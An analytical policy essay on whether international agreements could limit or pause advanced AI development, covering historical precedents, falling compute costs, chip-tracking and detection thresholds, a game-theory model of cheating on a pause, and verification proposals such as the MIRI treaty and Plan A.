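Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments agreed to phase out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. Every country has since joined, and they have ended almost all production of the chemicals it originally covered. Chemical companies developed replacements within a few years and expected to profit from them. The agreement restricted trade with countries that didn't join, and richer countries paid poorer ones to convert their factories, so most governments had more to gain by joining than by cheating.

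Some factories still used CFC-11, a banned chemical, to save a little on the cost of making insulating foam. Emissions rose for about five years before scientists who monitor the atmosphere reported the increase in 2018, even though every country had joined the treaty and instruments can detect the chemical anywhere on Earth. Governments had been reporting almost no production. Later measurements traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell again after the Chinese authorities acted.

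### Cloning and geoengineering

Scientists cloned a sheep in 1996, and nobody is known to have cloned a person since. Many countries have banned human cloning, but they give up almost nothing by obeying the ban. AI Impacts lists a related case, the genetic modification of human embryos. A researcher in China produced the first genetically edited babies in 2018, and the authorities there imprisoned him. His experiment showed that one laboratory could break the rule, but others didn't race to repeat it, because most other scientists condemned it and few had anything to gain.

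Geoengineering could bring very large gains. Climate change may cost the world hundreds of billions or even trillions of dollars a year, while common estimates put the initial cost of cooling the planet with reflective particles at only a few billion a year. No treaty specifically bans it, but nobody has tried it on a scale that could change the climate. Computer modelling has continued and a few people have released small amounts of material, so AI Impacts overstates the case when it says that opposition from scientists and activists has prevented even research.

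Geoengineering is a poor guide to AI, even though the total sums may be comparable with those in the milder growth forecasts. A country that cooled the planet would pay the whole cost and face any diplomatic penalty, while everyone else shared the benefit. But a country or company that used AI would keep much of the gain and might impose the risk on everyone else.

### Which precedent fits AI?

Erdil and Besiroglu expect restrictions on AI to resemble nuclear arms control more than the regulation of nuclear power. They expect governments to cooperate to some extent, but AI to spread anyway. AI Impacts thinks regulation could plausibly stifle AI while the rest of society carries on, as happened with American nuclear power. It accepts that most technologies never face such limits and that successful bans take a concerted effort.

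Arms control is the better guide to an agreement between rival powers, but it may be too hopeful. A bomb earns its owner no income, and an ally's promise of protection can replace much of its military value. If AI brought growth of 30 percent a year, the only comparable substitute for having one's own AI would be a share in someone else's. For domestic rules, nuclear power is a reasonable precedent as long as they sacrifice little growth. If Acemoglu's estimate of a 0.7 percent gain over ten years is right, a strict AI law would cost about as much as the United States may have lost by building so few reactors.

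The supply chain for AI hardware is a reason for more optimism about enforcing limits. AI Impacts notes that only one or a few companies can do the most advanced work at several stages of production, so a rule needs the cooperation of only a few governments. Britain had no such advantage, because capable mechanics in several countries learned to build spinning machines. Nuclear weapons require enriched uranium or plutonium, which are scarce, and controls on these materials have helped, but the weapons don't make anybody richer. No past case combines a possible tenfold gain in output with such a concentrated supply chain, so we can't tell from history which would matter more.

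Erdil and Besiroglu acknowledge that the record is sparse because few technologies have ever been able to raise output tenfold. They suggest only two, the machines of the Industrial Revolution and the farming methods of the Neolithic. They are right that there is no compelling evidence that regulation could have done more than delay either one, but the only attempt they describe is Britain's. Britain used the machines at home, trained thousands of people to run them, and tried only to keep other countries from having them. Foreign governments had good reason to reward smugglers, as Pennsylvania rewarded Hague. Britain's failure is therefore a closer precedent for one country's export controls than for a restriction that all the major powers want to keep.

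Agreements can fail too, especially when violations are hard to detect. The Soviet Union signed the 1972 treaty against biological weapons but kept developing them in secret.

AI Impacts also argues that preventing an invention is much easier than preventing its spread. Research depends on a few places with money, skilled people and reliable laws, and it doesn't simply move abroad when those places restrict it. During the pandemic, Russia and China approved vaccines before Western countries did, but their vaccines were less effective. Before an invention exists, officials also can't tell whether its promised benefits are real. Both arguments have some force. But China has far more AI expertise than most countries that might ignore a rule, and the promised benefits will become easier to believe in if AI starts to raise growth.

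Machines that can do most human work don't exist yet, so limiting the training of more capable systems would mean trying to prevent an invention, whereas banning the use of today's AI would mean trying to stop something that has already spread. The advantage of acting early would end with the first serious violation, which would show everyone else that the system could be built and what it was worth. Anyone who obtained the trained model could also copy it without repeating the research. After 1783, Philadelphia had a spinning mule but nobody who could assemble it. Using a stolen model would take a large supply of chips, but it wouldn't require an expert from the place where the model was developed.

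## Why might enforcement get harder as the years pass?

Most proposals for limiting AI would control compute, because it is the hardest input to copy or hide. A better algorithm or a trained model is information, and its owner can send it abroad in minutes. Chips are physical and expensive, and training a leading model takes 10,000 to 100,000 of them, according to *The Closing Window* (Barnett, 2026). Running 10,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips takes about 10 megawatts, roughly as much electricity as 8,000 American homes use.

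Very few companies can make advanced AI chips. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that TSMC in Taiwan produces almost all the advanced processors. ASML in the Netherlands is the only maker of the machines that print the finest circuits, and three companies make the special memory that AI chips need. With these companies' cooperation, governments could track nearly every new AI chip from the factory onwards.

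Enforcement gets harder over time because developers find methods that need less compute, each dollar buys more compute, and the number of chips in the world keeps growing.

### The falling cost of a fixed capability

Suppose that training a model to some fixed level of ability costs $C_0$ today. After $t$ years, training a model to the same level costs

$$C_t = \frac{C_0}{(a \times h)^t}$$

where $a$ is the yearly gain from algorithms and $h$ is the yearly gain from hardware. If better methods cut the compute needed to a third each year, $a$ is 3. The price of computing has halved about every 2.5 years, which makes $h$ about 1.32. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) uses almost the same figure, 1.3.

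The table applies the formula to a training run that costs 1 billion dollars today.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Cost after 1 year | After 3 years | After 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 758 million dollars | 435 million | 250 million |
| 3-fold | 253 million | 16 million | 1 million |
| 6-fold | 126 million | 2 million | 32,000 |
| 16-fold | 47 million | 106,000 | 240 |
| 60-fold | 13 million | 2,000 | 0.32 |

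If only hardware got cheaper, the run would still be far too expensive for most organisations after five years. With threefold algorithmic progress as well, thousands of ordinary companies could afford it, and with sixfold progress it would cost about as much as a new car.

High black-market prices delay this only briefly. If an evader pays five times the lawful price for chips, as some Chinese buyers may have done in late 2026, threefold algorithmic progress makes up for the markup in 14 months, and sixfold progress in nine.

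The formula covers only the final training run. A secret project must also pay for staff, data and failed experiments, and must know the better methods. These costs may fall much more slowly, so the lower figures in the table understate what an evader would spend.

More chips also make a given level of tracking less effective. Koopmanschap and Barten report that there are about 20.2 million advanced AI chips in the world, and that Epoch AI has traced 15.7 million of them to the companies that own them. If 1 percent of all these chips escaped tracking, about 200,000 would be untracked, enough for several large training runs. The total computing capacity of Nvidia's chips has been doubling about every ten months. If the capacity of all AI chips grows that fast, inspectors have to halve the untracked share every ten months to keep the untracked capacity from growing.

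### How fast do algorithms improve?

Estimates of $a$ have risen over the years, partly because researchers have changed what they measure. Erdil and Besiroglu cite two older estimates for computer vision, in which efficiency doubled every 16 months (1.7-fold a year) or every nine months (2.5-fold a year). For language models, the usual figure is about threefold a year, from a 2024 analysis led by Anson Ho. At that rate, a model that took 10,000 H100s to train in 2022 would have taken about 1,000 in 2024. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* gives a range of two- to sixfold a year.

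*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) estimates about sixfold progress, with a range from 1 (no progress) to 50. It combines 1,324 test scores, from 179 models and 38 benchmarks, into a single scale of ability. Ho's earlier analysis measured how well models predict text, which misses much of what developers do to a model after its initial training, such as teaching it to reason through problems. Benchmark scores capture more of this. But many companies don't disclose how much compute they use, and compute has grown while methods have improved, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed.

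The highest estimates, from 16- to 60-fold a year, are for catching up with a model that already exists. Aaron Scher of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that favours halting the development of more capable AI, looked at how cheaply later developers can do this. Their task is easier than the first developer's because they know the result is possible, can copy published methods, and can often train their model on the answers of a stronger one.

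The right estimate depends on the restriction. If licensed companies keep advancing and the rule only keeps others from following, evaders are catching up, so the high estimates apply. If a pause stops everyone, evaders trying to go beyond existing systems have no leader to copy, and a gain closer to three- or sixfold seems more plausible. Even that could be too high, because those gains came from open research by thousands of people.

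### Why the trend may not continue

Such extrapolation can fail badly. In the bottom row of the table, a billion-dollar training run would cost 32 cents in five years, which nobody expects. A 60-fold yearly gain can't last for long, though it might describe the first year or two after a new capability appears, when the easy savings are still available.

*On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a more specific reason for doubt. Ho's earlier estimate implies that language models became about 22,000 times as efficient over a decade. The paper tested the main innovations in small models, at around $10^{15}$ FLOP, and found a total gain of only about eightfold. Much of the difference comes from scale. The paper calculates that at 2023 compute budgets, around $10^{22}$ FLOP, just switching from an older type of neural network to the transformer design behind today's language models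 produced a 352-fold gain.

If large projects gain more from new methods than small ones do, an evader with few chips can't count on the average rate of progress, which would help enforcement. But the paper finds that the transformer accounts for 72 percent of the measured progress, counted in doublings, and that most of the rest came from a better balance between model size and the amount of data. Progress that depends on so few inventions could be slow for years and then make a monitoring system obsolete within months.

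*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* warns that automated research could also speed up progress. Progress could therefore be faster or slower than expected, and a government would be unwise to plan on a single value of $a$.

### What the human brain implies for the long run

Erdil and Besiroglu expect limits on training runs above about $10^{27}$ FLOP to be enforceable "for some time", because such runs need so much equipment, but they have doubts about later decades. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, and a person learns a profession from far less text than a language model reads. Human-level ability is therefore possible, at least in principle, with very little energy and data. They see no reason why AI's requirements shouldn't eventually fall to the brain's level or below.

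If that happened, a rule against training such systems would have to cover very small computers. Erdil and Besiroglu compare enforcing it to tracking every human birth in the world. They argue that long before then, governments would need increasingly widespread surveillance to enforce the same rule.

Carlsmith estimates the brain's computing at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second. At that rate, a brain would perform about $10^{24}$ FLOP over 30 years, a thousandth of $10^{27}$. If algorithmic progress cut the compute needed for a given ability threefold a year, that compute would fall by a factor of a thousand in a little over six years. At sixfold a year, it would take less than four.

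AI could take longer than six years to learn as efficiently as people, despite these figures. They count the computing a brain does in one lifetime, but leave out the hundreds of millions of years of evolution that shaped its structure. Nobody knows how to write software that learns as a child does, and Erdil and Besiroglu themselves expect the first systems able to replace people to need far more compute and data than a brain. The argument is a good reason not to rely on compute limits forever, but we can't tell from it when they would fail.

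Some violations would also still be hard to hide even if training became cheap. A country couldn't secretly run the billions of AI workers behind 30 percent growth, however little it cost to train the first one. As training costs fall, it becomes much harder to prevent the creation of a dangerous system than to prevent an economic boom based on it.

### Which measure fails first?

Koopmanschap and Barten define the enforcement breaking point as the compute requirement below which an enforcement measure no longer works. They divide enforcement into three jobs: preventing forbidden work on monitored chips, bringing all new chips under monitoring, and finding existing chips that someone has hidden. They conclude that finding hidden chips stops working first, when a violation takes less than about 10,000 H100-equivalents.

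A data centre that uses about 10 megawatts needs distinctive cooling equipment, which satellites can see. One a tenth of that size looks much like a hospital or a hotel. There are also far more small sites to check. One estimate puts the number of data centres worldwide at between 335 and 1,325 above 10 megawatts, and between 10,000 and 30,000 above 0.1 megawatts.

The other two jobs depend less on size. Inspectors already know where a monitored chip is, and if they can't tell what it is doing, they can have it switched off. New chips come from a handful of factories, which governments could close if tracking failed.

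The figure of 10,000 is much less certain than it looks. It rests on a single analysis, in which a computer program examined satellite images. The program found every data centre above 10 megawatts and missed all four smaller ones. Four sites is a very small sample, and intelligence agencies probably have better methods. But nobody was trying to hide these data centres. Koopmanschap and Barten think a site that a government actively concealed might go unnoticed even with 10,000 to 100,000 H100-equivalents.

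The next table shows how long algorithmic progress would take to shrink a training run that needs 100,000 H100-equivalents today, if the training time stays the same.

| Yearly gain from algorithms | Until 10,000 are enough | Until 1,000 are enough | Until 16 are enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3-fold | 2.1 years | 4.2 years | 8.0 years |
| 6-fold | 1.3 years | 2.6 years | 4.9 years |
| 16-fold | 10 months | 1.7 years | 3.2 years |
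| 60-fold | 7 months | 1.1 years | 2.1 years |

Cheaper or faster chips don't change these times, because an H100-equivalent is a fixed amount of computing. But more efficient chips make detection harder, because satellites and electricity meters respond to power use, and these chips do the same computing with less power. If energy efficiency improved as fast as price, a 10-megawatt site could hold 40,000 H100-equivalents in five years, so the breaking point would rise while the compute needed for a violation fell.

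### A limit that has to keep moving

The most detailed proposal for a worldwide halt deals with this problem by restricting research as well as compute. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted a treaty for MIRI that the United States and China would lead. It has these limits:

| Activity | Limit | Rule |
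|---|---|---|
| Training a new model | above $10^{24}$ FLOP | banned |
| Training a new model | $10^{22}$ to $10^{24}$ FLOP | needs approval and monitoring |
| Further training of an existing model | above $10^{23}$ FLOP | banned |
| Keeping AI chips together | above 16 H100-equivalents | only in monitored facilities |

These limits are strict, since between 50 and 100 models had used more than $10^{24}$ FLOP by mid-2025. Other proposals would ban training only above $10^{25}$ or $10^{27}$ FLOP. If algorithmic progress cuts the compute needed for a given capability threefold each year, it would take a little over six years to offset the thousandfold difference between the lowest and highest of these limits.

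Scher and colleagues chose the cluster limit to fit the training limits. Sixteen H100s cost about 500,000 dollars in 2025, so few individuals own that many. At a realistic speed, sixteen of these chips take about a week to perform $10^{22}$ FLOP and two years to perform $10^{24}$. Someone with an unmonitored cluster would therefore have to run it for a very long time to break the ban.

Algorithmic progress would undo this arrangement. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, then after five years $4 \times 10^{21}$ FLOP would produce what $10^{24}$ produces now, and sixteen H100s could do that much computation in three days. If efficiency grew sixfold each year, they would need about two hours. Governments could lower the limits, but enforcing them would eventually require monitoring home computers. Scher and colleagues doubt that this is possible and think it would be wrong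 to try.

Scher and colleagues argue that a limit on compute alone would let AI improve through better algorithms. Although they concede that restricting research is normally a bad idea, they would therefore ban research that makes general-purpose AI more capable or cheaper to train, along with research on more efficient AI chips. An international body would decide which work falls under the ban. Inspectors would interview researchers, keep track of where they work and protect whistleblowers. Work on particular uses, such as medical diagnosis or self-driving cars, could continue.

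I find that argument convincing for any halt meant to last more than a few years. I am less sure that the ban could work. In its favour, perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills to advance general-purpose AI, and most of them want to keep a legal job. But an algorithm can be a few pages of text and a government could employ researchers in secret, and satellites can't help find either.

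Small clusters would also remain hard to detect. A cluster of 16 H100-equivalents is about 600 times smaller than the smallest site that Koopmanschap and Barten expect satellites to find reliably. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that finding fewer than 100 chips could be quite difficult. They would rely on sales records, compulsory reporting and police, so governments would have to enforce the rule honestly at home.

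Part of the proposal may already be out of date. Scher and colleagues would let people keep using existing models, because in August 2025 those models didn't seem able to advance AI research much. A year later, Anthropic reported that AI was completing 26 percent of the company's research and development work with only high-level human supervision. If that figure is roughly right, a research ban would also have to cover what existing models do, and inspectors would have to monitor the use of AI as well as its training.

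### Which losses are permanent?

Barnett, who also worked on the MIRI treaty, considers how governments could lose the ability to restrict AI even if they later wanted to. If someone finds a way around the monitoring of known chips, inspectors can recover by switching the chips off until they have a better method. It would be harder to recover chips that had spread to many owners, or to regain control of chip production after more countries had learned to make chips. Barnett thinks it would be almost impossible to reverse the discovery of a better algorithm or the creation of a dangerous model.

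A model is especially hard to take back because training already leaves many copies of it on many chips. The largest openly available models take up about a terabyte, which fits on a cheap portable drive. A developer could delete every copy and still be unable to prove it to a rival government. Running a model also takes far less hardware than training it. If training a model takes 10,000 chips but running it takes eight, its release suddenly makes clusters of eight chips worth policing. If algorithmic progress cut the number of chips needed for training threefold each year, it would take more than six years to fall from 10,000 to eight.

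According to Barnett, nobody can say in advance how many untracked chips are too many, or which model will be the first that is too dangerous to release. He concludes that governments should act before they are sure they want a restriction, by tracking chips, keeping chip production concentrated and encouraging small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips. This conclusion depends on these steps being cheap, as he believes. He also ranks the losses by judgement rather than measurement, though his reasoning about copied files is hard to dispute.

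### What could slow the decline?

A research ban would be useful even if it only slowed algorithmic progress. If the gains that now take one year took two, every period in the table of training requirements would double. Starting from the threefold rate, evaders would have to wait 16 years instead of eight for the requirement to fall from 100,000 H100-equivalents to 16.

Limits on chip production would add to this effect. The MIRI treaty would let its governing council cap annual AI chip production at enough to replace old chips and allow modest expansion. Hidden chips would then wear out without replacements, provided that tracking kept new chips from reaching their owners. If chips last three years and a third of the hidden stock fails each year, its overall capability falls whenever algorithms improve by less than 1.5-fold a year. If chips last six years, the threshold is 1.2-fold. Algorithms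 currently improve much faster than either rate, so a production cap would need a fairly effective research ban alongside it. The cap would also raise the price of lawful computing, which would make smuggling more profitable.

Monitoring could improve too. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six ways for governments to check how others use their chips. Three are technical: security features inside the chips, devices that record the data passing between them, and sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. The other three rely on whistleblowers, interviews with staff and national intelligence agencies. Baker and colleagues think each could provide separate evidence of compliance, so an evader would have to defeat several at once.

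The human sources could be in use fairly soon, but people will probably be able to get around the technical ones until researchers solve several open problems. Baker and colleagues also consider only projects that use thousands of chips for several months. Better monitoring of such projects would make large violations much riskier, but it would do little against a project that needed only a few dozen chips. Whistleblowers could still report a small project, though fewer people would know about it.

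Lawful developers may also advance faster than evaders. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* finds that the compute used for the largest training runs has grown about fivefold a year. An evader with a constant budget can buy only about 1.3 times as much compute each year as hardware gets cheaper. If both sides use equally good algorithms, the lawful developers' advantage grows almost fourfold a year, and after five years it is nearly 800 times its starting size.

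If lawful developers stayed ahead of evaders, many violations would be less profitable, since customers could legally buy something better. Lawful developers could also use their stronger models to defend against attacks by weaker ones. But a model that can help someone make a biological weapon stays dangerous however far ahead the best models are. And under a worldwide pause, lawful developers would stop advancing, so evaders would no longer have to keep up with their progress.

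## Can rival countries keep an agreement to hold back?

A government that had signed a worldwide pause agreement would be the most capable of evading it. It could fund a secret project with taxes, and its police would protect the project instead of raiding it. Other governments would have to discover the project and respond before it overtook them. The time they have to do this is the response window.

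*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) estimates how long this window would last between two rival powers and examines whether both would pay for enough inspections to make cheating unattractive. It finds that a pause can become harder to keep each month even while both sides obey it.

### How long can a leader afford to wait?

Gan, an economist at Texas A&M University, models a leader and a follower whose AI is six months behind. The follower advances through its own research and by copying the leader. Copying closes a fixed share of the remaining gap each month, so it slows down as the follower gets closer. If the leader stops and the follower's own research continues at a steady speed, the follower catches up after

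$$\frac{\ln(1+u)}{\delta}\ \text{months}$$

where $\delta$ is the share of the gap that copying closes each month, and $u$ is the ratio of copying to the follower's own research when the leader stops. A follower that has kept pace mostly by copying therefore takes much longer than six months to close a six-month gap.

Gan sets the time at 12 months, based on the judgement of a group of AI forecasters, and fits the rest of his model to it. In the full version of the model, where research also speeds up as AI improves, the follower gets 81 percent of its initial progress from copying, though nobody has measured that share.

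Now suppose both countries stop improving their AI but keep building data centres. Gan assumes that compute doubles every six months, and that quadrupling compute doubles the speed of research. The gap between the two countries' AI stays the same, but the later the follower starts cheating, the more chips it has and the faster it catches up. A leader that judged its safety by the gap alone would miss this. A follower that starts on the first day of the pause needs 12 months to catch up. One that starts after a year needs 8.6 months, and one that starts after two years needs 5.7.

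### What each country stands to gain

Each country can either pause or advance. Gan gives a country a value $Y$ for surviving, whoever controls the most advanced AI, and a further value $Z$ for controlling it. If both countries pause or both race, each gets half of $Z$. A catastrophe destroys everything, and its probability is 10 percent if both pause, 20 percent if one advances and 40 percent if both do. Developing AI costs 0.8 and waiting costs 0.2. With $Y=1$ and $Z=4$, a country's payoffs are as follows:

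| What happens | Calculation | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| It advances while its rival pauses | 0.8 × (1 + 4) − 0.8 | 3.2 |
| Both pause | 0.9 × (1 + 2) − 0.2 | 2.5 |
| Both race | 0.6 × (1 + 2) − 0.8 | 1.0 |
| It pauses while its rival advances | 0.8 × 1 − 0.2 | 0.6 |

Both countries prefer a shared pause to a race. But without inspections, each does better by advancing, whether the other pauses (3.2 versus 2.5) or advances (1.0 versus 0.6). Game theorists call this a prisoner's dilemma.

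### How much monitoring would deter cheating?

If inspectors discover a secret project in time, the other country restarts and the cheat gets only the payoff from a race. Let $m$ be the rate per month at which inspectors would discover such a project, and $w$ the response window in months. Cheating doesn't pay if

$$m \ge \frac{1}{w}\,\ln\frac{B-R}{C-R}$$

where $B$ is the payoff from cheating undetected (3.2), $C$ the payoff from a shared pause (2.5) and $R$ the payoff from a race (1.0). The logarithm comes to 0.383, so a window of 12 months requires a discovery rate of about 3.2 percent a month. Halving the window doubles the monitoring needed.

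Each country will spend at most 1.5 on monitoring, which is what it gains from pausing instead of racing. In Gan's example, monitoring costs each country 27 times the monthly discovery rate, $m$, so neither will pay for a rate above 5.6 percent. That rate is just enough to deter cheating when the window is 6.9 months long, which Gan calls the critical window. If the window is shorter, the countries would rather race than pay for the inspections needed to deter cheating.

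| Month of the pause | Time a cheating follower needs to catch up | Discovery rate needed, per month | Payoff from pausing, after paying for monitoring |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.0 months | 3.2% | 1.64 |
| 12 | 8.6 months | 4.4% | 1.30 |
| 18 | 7.1 months | 5.4% | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.7 months | 6.7% | 0.70 |

Racing has a payoff of 1.0, so the agreement stops being worthwhile at month 18.9. If monitoring cost half as much, cooperation would hold through month 31.8 of the planned 36, and after that the pause would end before a country that cheated could catch up. If monitoring cost twice as much, the countries would never agree to pause. If the leader needed two months to restart, the agreement would stop being worthwhile earlier, at month 10.9.

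Deterrence is a weak standard here. At the lowest discovery rate that deters cheating, inspectors would catch a cheat in time in only 32 percent of cases. That is enough to deter a government that weighs its odds coolly, since it would lose more from a failed attempt than it would gain from a successful one, but it would hardly reassure the other side. A leader that wanted to cut a cheat's chance of success to 10 percent would need six times as much monitoring at the start of the pause. By Gan's formula, that would cost 5.2, more than three times a country's total gain from the agreement.

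### Which assumptions matter most?

Gan states that no evidence guides the values of $Y$ and $Z$, and his other national values are also illustrative, so the dates aren't forecasts. The shrinking window is a more robust result, because it depends only on a growing stock of compute and a follower that can use it in secret.

The dates depend heavily on how much the follower copies from the leader. If the follower had as much compute as the leader and was still six months behind, but made all its progress through its own research, it would catch up in 4.4 months. That is shorter than the critical window, so a pause couldn't start unless monitoring became much cheaper. Whether the United States could safely pause alongside China therefore depends partly on how much of Chinese developers' progress comes from copying American work, which is hard for either government to know.

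Gan also treats being overtaken during the pause as a decisive loss. In his simulation, a follower that cheats from the first day passes the paused leader. But if the leader waits the full 36 months and then restarts, it is still the first to reach AI that surpasses human scientists in every field. If governments cared only about who reached that level first, the follower would have little reason to cheat. The model suits situations where a temporary lead is itself dangerous, for example because the follower could use it to attack.

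The example also gives the follower a fixed 12 months to respond if the leader cheats. Growing compute would help a cheating leader too, and in one version that allows for this, cooperation fails at month 12.4. Cooperation lasts until month 25.5 if both countries promise to do the same amount of safety research, checked by the same inspectors, because this makes the pause safer and so more valuable.

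### What would faster growth do?

Economic growth could enter this model in several ways. It makes $Z$ larger if only the country in control of AI can enjoy it, and $Y$ larger if it reaches every surviving country, whoever is ahead. If countries miss out on growth while they pause, they lose more by waiting.

The next table uses Gan's formula with new values and leaves the rest of his example unchanged. The results are not Gan's, and the dates are approximate.

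| Change to the example | Critical window | Cooperation lasts until |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.9 months | month 19 |
| Value of control doubles ($Z$ from 4 to 8) | 8.9 months | month 11 |
| Value every survivor receives doubles ($Y$ from 1 to 2) | 4.3 months | month 31 |
| Both double | 6.8 months | month 19 |
| Cost of waiting doubles (from 0.2 to 0.4) | 10.9 months | month 4 |

Doubling the value of control makes both pausing and cheating more attractive. A country's gain from pausing instead of racing rises from 1.5 to 2.1, because a race puts its half of a larger prize at risk. But its gain from cheating successfully instead of racing rises from 2.2 to 4.2, so the temptation to cheat grows more than the willingness to pay for inspections. Doubling what every survivor receives has the opposite effect, because countries then have more to lose in a catastrophe and a country that cheats gains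 little that it wouldn't have had anyway.

If both values double, the effects almost cancel out. Who receives the growth therefore matters as much as its size. A boom that made one country dominant would strain the agreement far more than an equally large boom that enriched both.

The cost of waiting has an even stronger effect. If it rose from 0.2 to 0.5, the countries would never agree to pause. This cost would be high if the boom depended on the systems that the agreement held back, and lower if existing AI could produce much of the growth.

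Shared growth can also weaken the threat that deters countries from cheating. Once $Y$ reaches 3, a country that discovers cheating would rather stay paused than endanger its wealth in a race, so its threat to restart would not deter cheating. Yet a country still benefits from cheating until $Y$ passes 8. Between those values, Gan's kind of agreement fails however good the inspectors are, and the countries would need another way to punish cheating.

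Rapid growth would probably speed up chip production too. Gan finds that if compute doubled every three months instead of six, cooperation would fail at month 10.9.

### Plan A

*AI 2040*, a plan the AI Futures Project published in July 2026, is meant to let both powers grow rich on AI without either pulling ahead. It describes a world in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than any person, from 2030 to 2040. The project, whose forecasters supplied Gan's figure of 12 months, calls this Plan A because it is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the project thinks people can slow superintelligence down but can't prevent it.

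In the scenario, the two governments reach a deal in 2029. They take joint control of the supply of new chips, find the existing ones, and move nearly all of them to data centres that each side's auditors can inspect. Unlike Scher and colleagues, who would halt general progress, they let AI keep improving under a ceiling that both countries raise together. In 2035 they pause AI at the level of the best human experts and use it to work on making more capable systems safe. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a blog post by a contributor to the plan, explains that they don't go more slowly because treaties tend to break down. New START, which limited American and Russian nuclear weapons, ran into trouble over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026.

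Daniel Kokotajlo, who leads the project, described its principles in the 80,000 Hours interview *AI 2027’s author returns with a plan to change the ending*. Besides slowing down, companies would publish how they train their models, and firms in many countries would be able to catch up with the leaders. The two governments would also make the build-up of compute reversible. If the deal collapsed, each could disable the data centres the other had built since the deal began, either with remote switches or by attacking sites placed in third countries. For example, the United States might build in Mongolia and China in Canada, so that destroying a site would be less likely to start a war.

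Kokotajlo's reason is the problem Gan models. Compute keeps growing during a slowdown, so if the deal failed, the race that followed would be faster than the one the deal had prevented. Destroying the new chips would return both countries to roughly where they started.

A five-year pause may be more feasible than Gan's figure of 19 months of cooperation suggests, because he assumes that a cheating country can secretly use its national research programme. Under Plan A, it would have only the chips that inspectors had missed. Astral Codex Ten reports that the AI Futures Project expects to trace 98.5 percent of existing chips, and that a secret project using the other 1.5 percent would need more than ten years to gain a decisive advantage. Gan's equation for research gives a similar result when applied to this case, which he doesn't consider. With a hidden stock equal to 1.5 percent of the leader's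 chips, used only for research and never enlarged, a cheating country would take about 15 years to make the progress that the leader could make in 18 months at full speed.

This is the best argument that a long pause could work. Inspections don't have to catch every violation if they can keep violations small. But the 15-year figure doesn't account for better algorithms, which could make the hidden chips several times as useful each year. Publishing research would make this worse, since a secret project could read everything that open projects discovered.

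Plan A would also limit differences in growth. In its scenario, the economy roughly doubles every year, far above the 30 percent growth rate that counts as explosive. Astral Codex Ten calculates that if America grew by 150 percent a year and China by 100 percent, the ratio of America's economy to China's would increase ninefold in ten years. The countries therefore confine AI-driven growth to special zones that they all monitor, and cap it at one doubling a year by limiting and trading the right to use compute. In Gan's terms, they try to make this growth increase $Y$ instead of $Z$.

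Neither the American nor the Chinese government has shown much interest so far in the deal, which would give China access to American methods while the United States kept its advantage in chips. Kokotajlo thinks Chinese leaders probably believe time is on their side but might change their minds if they came to see the American lead in compute as lasting. The plan puts the chance of a deal like this at 5 to 20 percent.

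### What would inspectors check?

Harack, Trager and colleagues, in *Verification for International AI Governance*, note that an agreement's political feasibility can hinge on whether governments can tell if others are complying. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), an advisory brief, names compute as one of the most promising things to check, partly because advanced AI can't do without it. The main methods answer different questions:

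| What inspectors need to know | How they could find out | What they might still miss |
|---|---|---|
| How many new chips there are | Count them at the factories | Chips made before the agreement |
| Where existing chips are | Follow sales records and visit data centres | Chips that smugglers have moved |
| What declared chips are doing | Record the data entering and leaving each cluster | Whether the agreement allows that work |
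| Whether there are hidden sites | Use intelligence agencies, whistleblowers and signs such as power use | Small or well-concealed sites |

*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster IO* (2026) proposes a way to answer the third question. Inspectors would get a record, which the cluster's owner couldn't alter, of all the data passing in and out of the cluster. They could use it to check the owner's account of the work done there. Somebody would still have to decide whether that work broke the rules, and the method can't help with undeclared chips.

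Monitoring declared sites would be cheap compared with the sites themselves. Kokotajlo's team estimates that the first equipment would cost less than 10 billion dollars, and that monitoring would add between 0.1 and 1 percent to the cost of each new data centre. According to Astral Codex Ten, the technology should take one or two years to develop. If these estimates are right, cost is unlikely to stop governments from inspecting declared chips, though they may still object to letting a rival see so much.

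Smuggling makes the search for existing chips harder. Kokotajlo points out that China might sincerely want a deal but be unable to prove where all its chips were. American officials would then suspect a secret project even if there wasn't one. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smuggled chips made up about 3 percent of the world's computing capacity at the end of 2025, twice the share expected to remain untraced under Plan A. The smuggled chips' owners presumably know where they are, so the Chinese government could find many of them if it tried. But tracing 98.5 percent of chips, as the plan envisages, depends on that cooperation, since the original sales records won't show where a smuggled chip ended up.

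### Koonin's objections

Steven Koonin, a physicist and former US energy official, thinks a comprehensive AI treaty would be futile. *Regulating AI Development* (Koonin 2026), his working paper for the Hoover Institution at Stanford, begins with the problem of verification. Nuclear inspectors can look for enrichment plants and measure uranium, and even biological weapons leave some traces, such as orders for dangerous DNA sequences. In his view AI leaves none, because a data centre training a dangerous model looks like one forecasting the weather, and anyone can copy the finished model in seconds.

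Koonin's objection holds for models and small projects. His example is a 70-billion-parameter model trained on rented chips, but a pause would mainly target far larger training runs. Those runs are much harder to hide, and Koonin doesn't discuss how few factories make the chips they need. His objection will become stronger as the compute needed for dangerous systems falls, but it doesn't show that verification would fail now.

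Koonin's argument about self-interest is stronger. He writes that countries keep agreements that demand little of them and break those that demand a lot, citing climate treaties, whose results have fallen far short of their aims. AI offers military power as well as income, so the temptation to break an agreement would be greater. He also expects the burden to be uneven. Outsiders can see whether a democracy with open research is complying, but an authoritarian government can hide what it does, so a treaty might restrain only the more honest side.

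An agreement could deal with the unevenness by making inspections a condition of joining. In Gan's model, neither country has to trust the other or act against its own interests. But the model supports much of Koonin's case, because the countries stop cooperating once inspections cost more than the agreement is worth to them.

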